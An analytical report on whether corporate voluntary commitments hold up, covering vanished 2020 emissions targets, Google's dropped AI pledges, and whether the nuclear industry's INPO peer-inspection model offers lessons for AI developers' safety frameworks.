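Most of the commitments described so far attracted a lawsuit, a study or a disaster, so they can't show what usually happens to a promise. A better test is a large group of similar promises due in the same year, and corporate emissions targets for 2020 come close to that. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms with 2020 targets. By the firms' own reports, 633 met their targets and 88 failed. The other 320, almost a third, stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the result.

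### Targets that vanished

The data come from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which sends companies a climate questionnaire every year. Jiang and colleagues kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

Jiang and colleagues counted a target as met if the firm reported achieving it, as failed if the firm still reported on it in 2021 but had fallen short, and as disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it before 2021 while it was still unfinished. They left out firms that had stopped answering CDP altogether, since a merger or another business event probably explains why they stopped.

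By 2020, Finland's national airline, Finnair, no longer mentioned its target for that year in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set new goals of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

A vanished target isn't necessarily a missed one, because some firms replaced theirs with something more ambitious. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the silence either, since only 15 percent of these firms stopped reporting in 2020 itself. For firms whose targets concerned total emissions rather than emissions per unit of output, Jiang and colleagues could check the actual figures, and 63.2 percent would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 firms, the true number of misses would be:

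88 + 0.632 × 320 ≈ 290 of 1,041 firms, or 28 percent

That is more than three times the 8.5 percent in the reports. Even this estimate may be low, because a firm that met one target and let another vanish counted as a success.

The 61 percent who succeeded don't prove that targets work, since the study has no matched group of firms without targets.

### What a missed target cost

The failures were on record with CDP, which gives investors access to its data, but hardly anyone drew attention to them. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the shortfall, and 16 of those used plain words such as "missed". Twelve firms issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them.

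The press covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three companies had already admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the targets that disappeared.

A comparison of firms that missed their environmental targets with firms that met them, before and after the results became available, showed no significant difference in share prices, environmental shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. The one exception was a lower MSCI environmental score for firms that missed easy targets. Only 88 firms missed their targets, so a small penalty could have gone undetected, but a severe one probably would not have.

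Publicity may have hurt the firms that received it. In the roughly two weeks around the headlines about their missed targets, shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by 5.8 and 4.2 percent relative to what market movements would predict. Both companies also received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. But these are only two companies, and other news could have moved their shares in that time. Jiang and colleagues also point out that if reporters learn of failures mainly from companies that admit them, publicity hurts the candid companies and not those that go quiet.

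Announcing a target, by contrast, brought rewards. Media sentiment and environmental scores from two rating firms improved, much as joining the bank climate alliance had raised members' ratings. But the study found no significant rise in share prices. A later paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), reports that share prices tended to fall after 2,417 such announcements, and fell further when the firm's disclosures were more credible. Investors may expect a company to spend money on a believable target. The approval that Meyer and Rowan described therefore seems to come from raters and the press, who reward the promise and seldom check the result.

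### Press coverage and disclosure rules

About 30 percent of firms with heavy press coverage on greenhouse gases let their targets disappear, against 32 percent of firms with light coverage. With roughly 510 firms in each group, chance could easily produce that gap. The link between coverage and outright failure is somewhat clearer, with 7 percent of heavily covered firms failing against 10 percent of lightly covered ones. Targets also disappeared less often in countries with a freer press, at 29 percent against 34. Jiang and colleagues suggest that media monitoring may hold firms to account, which is plausible, but large, well-known firms attract more coverage and can also afford more engineers to cut their emissions.

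The pattern for disclosure law is much stronger, and it is the opposite of what one might expect. Where the law required firms to disclose environmental information, 34 percent let their targets disappear, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Firms under such laws may face more pressure to succeed, which makes quietly dropping a target less damaging than missing it. Or firms elsewhere may report successes they haven't achieved, so fewer of them need to drop targets quietly.

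The first explanation fits the four-cost model well, because a disclosure law makes a failure easier to notice but may leave silent withdrawal with almost no consequences.

Neither explanation is established, because countries with disclosure laws differ from others in many other ways. Targets disappeared at 22 percent of American firms and 35 percent of firms in the European Union, but the two also differ in their industries, courts and investors. Industry matters, since targets disappeared more often in high-emitting sectors, where they are harder to meet.

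Jiang and colleagues favour a rule requiring firms to disclose their targets and report progress every year. Failing to disclose or report would then be a breach in itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule covering certain targets in March 2024. Efforts to rescind it were continuing in 2026, according to Jones's *Emission Impossible*, a report for the Conference Board, a business research group.

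### The targets in force now

Companies have kept most of their current targets, at least in name. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) counted 1,246 large listed companies with net-zero targets in November 2026, one more than a year earlier. The share of tracked companies with targets rose from 63 to 64 percent only because the tracker followed 30 fewer companies. Of all the governments and companies it follows, 92 percent had the same or a similar status as in 2025. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) called the retreats by BP, Shell, Equinor and the departing banks outliers, which still seems right for outright withdrawal.

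However, a count of targets doesn't show whether companies have changed what those targets require. Among the world's 50 largest listed companies, the tracker found that more had weakened or dropped emissions targets than had strengthened them, mostly since 2024 and particularly in finance and in oil and gas. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes several such changes. HSBC moved its net-zero date for its own operations, travel and supply chain from 2030 to 2050, and said on a web page that it had "revisited" the goal. UBS postponed a target from 2025 to 2035 and disclosed this on page 44 of a report. Volvo lowered its 2030 target from a 75 percent cut to a range of 65 to 75 percent.

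In these cases, companies rewrote their targets, though a company may have good reasons to do so, such as better data or a technology that arrived late. Other companies have made their targets more substantial. The share with an implementation plan rose from 69 to 78 percent in a year, and the share that met all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria rose from 7 to 11 percent.

The emissions figures are less encouraging than the plans. Jones reports that 84 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025. Of those with a target for direct emissions, 58 percent reported that these emissions stayed flat or rose between 2021 and 2025. Some may have made their cuts before 2021, and many have until 2030 or later, so the figures don't prove that they will miss their targets. But only 24 percent of the sustainability executives polled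 were confident about most of their goals. As 2030 approaches, many companies may have to choose between admitting failure and saying nothing, as firms did in 2020.

### Two promises by Google

Google abandoned one AI commitment within days and another after more than six years. In June 2018 it published a set of AI principles after thousands of employees had petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Dozens of workers had resigned, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

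The pledge was more than ceremonial at first, since Google also let the Maven contract lapse (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). On February 4, 2025, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance. Two senior executives wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Like the banks that left their alliance, Google changed its promise after the political climate changed, and no new exposure seems to have forced it to.

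The ethics council was meant to help Google apply the same principles. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) announced eight outside members and plans for four meetings and a public report. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that within a week of the March 26 launch, one person had declined to serve and Google staff were petitioning against another. The main target was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. By April 1, almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Google ended the council on April 4.

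Critics objected to who sat on Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), and Google closed it before it met, so nobody found out whether it would have been ceremonial. Google lost little by closing it, because it had not started work. One member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, had expected the council to spend a whole day testing a draft policy on face recognition. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she estimates that this would have taken at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from its members.

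### The cases side by side

| Commitment | Adopted | First serious exposure | Form of scrutiny | Changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | 1988 | 2000 | Academic study | 2002 | Kept, with compulsory audits announced |
| Nike's supplier code | 1992 | 1996 | Press and campaigners | May 1998 | Stronger promises, mixed results in factories |
| DWS's ESG research policy | 2018 | August 2021 | Former executive, then regulators | September 2021 | Partly carried out, and claims reduced |
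| Google's weapons pledge | June 2018 | November 2021, arguably | Press | February 2025 | Withdrawn |
| Google's ethics council | March 2019 | Within a week | Staff and outside critics | April 2019 | Withdrawn |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | April 2021 | April 2021 or April 2024 | Campaigners, then researchers | From December 2024 | Members left, and it closed in October 2025 |
| TotalEnergies' neutrality claims | May 2021 | March 2022 | Lawsuit | After the October 2025 ruling | Claims removed |
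| Mercer's fund exclusions | November 2021 | July 2022 | Campaign group | July 2022 to March 2023 | Claims removed |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | None before the change | None that forced it | February 2026 | Replaced with narrower conditions |
| OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards | April 2025 | February 2026 | Watchdog group | August 2026 | Monitoring extended after an accident |

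The time from exposure to the first change ranges from a day at Mercer to more than three years at TotalEnergies. Averaging these intervals would be a mistake because the sample includes only cases that journalists, courts or researchers wrote about. A list of 2020 emissions targets compiled from press reports would have included three of the 88 that failed and none of the 320 that disappeared.

Commitments still in force cause a different problem, since they have no end date and their survival times can't yet be averaged. Suppose outsiders exposed ten hollow commitments five years ago. Companies dropped four of them, after one, one, two and four years, and still keep the other six.

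average for the four that ended = (1 + 1 + 2 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2 years

lowest possible average for all ten = (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 × 5) ÷ 10 = 3.8 years

Most of the exposed commitments have already lasted five years, so counting only those that ended, which gives a figure of two years, understates how long they last. The true average could be far above 3.8 years, depending on how much longer the six surviving commitments last.

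The date of exposure is also uncertain. The banks started leaving their alliance more than three and a half years after the campaigners' first attack, but eight months after press reports of the lending study. The table dates the exposure of Google's weapons pledge to a *Wired* article, cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office, on the company's renewed work with the Pentagon. But the pledge did not bar all military work, so the article may not have exposed a breach.

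A sound estimate would start from a full list of commitments, famous or not, and measure what share of those in force at the start of each year ended during that year. The climate figures allow a very rough estimate: if 8 percent of targets changed status every year, about half would remain unchanged after eight years. But the 8 percent includes governments and newly adopted targets, and it misses companies that weakened a target without renaming it. In July 2026 Net Zero Tracker released a history of the net-zero targets of more than 4,000 governments and companies since 2015, which could supply better start and end dates. Researchers would still have to find out when, if ever, outsiders exposed each broken promise.

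## Does evidence from other industries apply to AI developers?

Five features help explain why some industries kept their commitments better than others: what a company loses by withdrawing, whether outsiders can observe compliance, whether one company can bear the cost alone, who inside the company defends the commitment, and whether one company's accident harms all the others. For example, an American utility that leaves the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's own inspection body, may lose the insurance on its reactors, whereas a bank could leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance whenever it liked.

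Nuclear power's INPO is the most complete example of strong industry self-regulation. AI researchers often look to nuclear power for guidance, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so.

### How nuclear utilities came to police one another

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission on the accident wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and by the end of 1980 every US utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined. They had cooperated little before the accident, but now one badly run plant threatened them all. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of the change,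 takes its title from this shared risk.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO worked in 2010. Every two years, about 20 people inspected each site. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks at the plant and watched its crew handle simulated emergencies. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

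INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. Responsible Care also embarrassed laggards at closed meetings, but its members had graded themselves.

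Poor grades cost money too. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to the plants and charges less for well-graded sites. It requires its members to belong to INPO or to arrange equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried to do without INPO. Federal law also gives each utility a stake in the others' safety. If an accident leads to claims beyond the owner's primary insurance, every licensee must contribute, up to $95.8 million per plant in 2004, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit office. With 104 reactors, the most they could owe for one accident was:

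104 × $95.8 million ≈ $10 billion

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also had the legal power to close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Even with all this pressure on the owner, more than three years passed between INPO's first reports of these problems and the executives' departures.

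The two bodies still work together. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the regulator finds out, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

INPO keeps its grades secret, so public exposure plays almost no part in this system. Secrecy probably makes utilities more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether INPO is strict enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

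### What happened to safety

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, followed 47 US plants through 5,349 periods of operation that began between 1976 and 1991. They studied unplanned shutdowns, which usually follow an equipment failure or an operator's mistake. Most begin with a scram, a rapid shutdown that strains the plant and raises the risk of a serious accident. Their data give a simple rate:

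unplanned shutdowns per year of operation = share of periods that ended in one × 365 ÷ average length of a period in days

For 1976 to 1979 this is 0.73 × 365 ÷ 26.1, or about 10. For 1986 to 1991 it is 0.61 × 365 ÷ 53.3, or about 4.

After allowing for how recently each plant had been repaired and refuelled, David and colleagues found that most of the improvement came after 1985, and mainly at the plants that had been worst. Most of the others did not improve significantly. One would expect this pattern if chief executives were pressuring laggards. But the NRC was also watching plants more closely in those years, and every utility had joined INPO, so the study had no non-members to compare and can't separate the effect of pressure from chief executives from that of NRC oversight.

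Later improvements in reactor safety may have had another cause. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. An independent producer loses revenue whenever its reactor stops, so the new owners may have had more reason to prevent breakdowns.

Two sets of inspectors also missed a major hazard. In March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had been spreading for several years, and GAO called it the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016) points out that the NRC reported how far the corrosion had reduced safety margins on the same day it announced that Davis-Besse was one of its top-rated plants.

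American nuclear plants became safer, and peer inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), backed by a regulator, probably helped. Nobody knows how much INPO would have achieved without the regulator.

### AI developers on the same five features

| | Chemical firms | Banks in the climate alliance | Nuclear utilities | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders observe compliance? | Emissions yes, management practices hardly | Targets yes, lending only with special data | Peers, the insurer and the regulator can, but the public can't | Mostly from what developers publish, though a few evaluators see more |
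| Can one company bear the cost alone? | Usually, but with little to gain | Yes, but rivals take the loans | Yes, and fewer shutdowns repay some of it | Tests and filters yes, a long pause probably not |
| What does withdrawal cost? | Membership of the trade association | Very little | Possibly the plant's insurance | Mainly criticism |
| Who inside defends the commitment? | Chief executives who sign a yearly form | Sustainability staff | Managers who can lose their jobs over a bad grade | Safety researchers and many other employees |
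| Does one accident harm all? | Yes, as after Bhopal | No | Yes, severely | Partly, so far |

Outsiders can judge how large an AI developer's operations are more easily than how careful it is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A government could therefore find out who is training a very large model, but it couldn't learn from chip sales whether staff took a warning in a safety test seriously. To learn that, someone has to work inside the company, as METR's reviewers have begun to do, though the company can end their access.

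No insurer has as much power over AI developers as the utilities' insurer has over its members. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy enough cover, and that companies such as Google and Microsoft insure themselves through subsidiaries. He wants developers to found their own mutual insurer. Trout now works for a company in the AI insurance business, but he has a good answer to the common objection that nobody can price such an unfamiliar risk. Nuclear insurers had very little data, but by the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which was much closer to the truth than the government's estimate of one in 20,000. Persuading fierce rivals to open their work to an insurer they jointly owned would probably be harder than pricing the risk.

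Trout also warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt the whole industry. Each developer therefore wants the others to be careful, but may be tempted to leave the expense to them. It is less clear how much the public would blame all developers for one company's accident. Nash observed in *Industry Codes of Practice* that American industries with environmental codes mostly sold materials to other firms. The public saw their risks but not their benefits, and blamed them all for one company's faults. Nash thought drug companies had no such code partly because patients feel the benefits of drugs directly. Like drug companies, AI developers sell to the public under their own names. After the attack on Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, but the governor's proposals would tighten the rules for other developers too.

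### Staff who care and can leave

AI developers' employees are unusually well placed to defend a safety commitment. Many worry about the technology they are building, and competitors are eager to hire them. Protests by Google's staff helped end a military contract in 2018 and an ethics council in 2019. According to Karnofsky, many departments at Anthropic worked on classifiers to meet a public goal. The head of compliance at the mining company in Crilly and colleagues' study believed in his policy too, but he had little influence.

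But employees who care about safety don't always defend the promises that outsiders value. Google still dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, and Karnofsky, who had helped develop policies like Anthropic's, led the rewrite that ended the company's promise to pause. Many employees sincerely believe that a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones, and some also own shares in their employer. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed.

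A resignation also removes a defender of the commitment from the company. Safety staff can do more if they have the power to stop work while still employed. OpenAI gave them some of that power in August 2026 with its rule on halting work after serious alarms. So far, AI employees have had more success getting safeguards built than holding a company to a promise that would let its rivals get ahead.

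### Few firms and fast change

AI has few leading developers, so they can watch one another closely. According to Lawfare, all the major ones except xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) examined aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary safety initiatives could also serve an important function in AI.

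Some developers have asked for a stronger body. In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested one that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Anthropic and OpenAI also published federal proposals that month, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy discuss his plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. By September the Trump administration was reportedly considering something similar (*Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

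The Cato Institute warns that Congress generally can't give a private body coercive power without supervising it, and that close supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation is meant to avoid. INPO largely avoids this problem because membership is formally voluntary, and the pressure to stay comes from the insurer and the regulator.

The speed of change in AI is a serious reason to expect AI frameworks to do worse. The oil-spill commission doubted that even offshore drillers could copy INPO exactly, because nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs. AI developers often release several models a year, so inspectors who came every two years would miss most of them. INPO also has trouble with new technology in its own industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal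 pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, and that another said it was too early to commit.

Competition is another obstacle. Utilities that sold power at regulated prices lost little by sharing what they had learned, while AI developers in several countries compete for the same customers. RAND cites competitive pressure as one reason to question whether self-regulation can keep AI systems secure. US export controls have also forced INPO to share less with foreign operators.

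AI safety tests are also much harder to interpret than a count of unplanned shutdowns. Even with Anthropic's private data, METR's researchers could only lean towards an answer on whether the company's models had crossed a threshold. A grade of 4 embarrasses a utility's chief executive because the others in the room believe it, and a result as uncertain as METR's may be less convincing.

### Young or hollow

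Defenders of the frameworks reply that it is too early to judge them. Several companies published their first ones around the AI Action Summit of February 2025, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. INPO also had a difficult start, and some members challenged it in its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It gained more authority after senior executives reviewed the matter. Most of the fall in unplanned shutdowns came later, so an observer in 1984 might have dismissed INPO too soon. But Responsible Care also started weakly, and after more than a decade it had still expelled no members.

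A commitment that is new rather than ceremonial should become harder to evade over time. Outsiders should gain more power to check it, and a developer that falls short should change its conduct, not just the commitment's wording. By 1985 INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, had more than 400 employees and was inspecting its members' plants. The record of AI developers is mixed. Anthropic has let evaluators into the company but narrowed the conditions under which it must pause. OpenAI answered a complaint about its safeguards by promising clearer wording, then extended its monitoring after an accident.

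The number of lapses is a poor measure of whether a developer is learning, because closer checking finds more lapses. If evaluators find 4 lapses in 10 releases one year and 8 in 40 the next, the count has doubled but the rate has halved, from 40 to 20 percent. A falling rate would suggest that the developer is learning, provided the evaluators choose what to check and the developer hasn't loosened the rules.

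### What carries over

The findings about wording apply best to AI developers, because a developer can rewrite its framework much as a fund manager can rewrite an advertisement. Companies with green claims or emissions targets often changed the text when that was cheaper than changing their conduct, and several AI developers have done the same. The research on audits also applies well, since nothing about AI suggests that weak audits would work better there. Audits of procedures did not reduce chemical emissions, and Gap's suppliers improved after failing an audit only once failure carried a penalty.

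INPO's success is only weak evidence about AI developers. Like nuclear operators, they are few and may suffer from one another's accidents, but they have no common insurer, no operating licence to lose and no agreed measure of safety. The few cases in which staff turned a hollow policy into a real one are also weak evidence, although AI employees have more influence than most. Responsible Care's better record on accidents is an uncertain guide too, because much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people outside the company.

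None of the numerical estimates from other industries apply to AI developers. The share of companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets doesn't predict how many AI developers will break a promise. The date when the banks left their alliance depended on American politics, so it doesn't predict this either.
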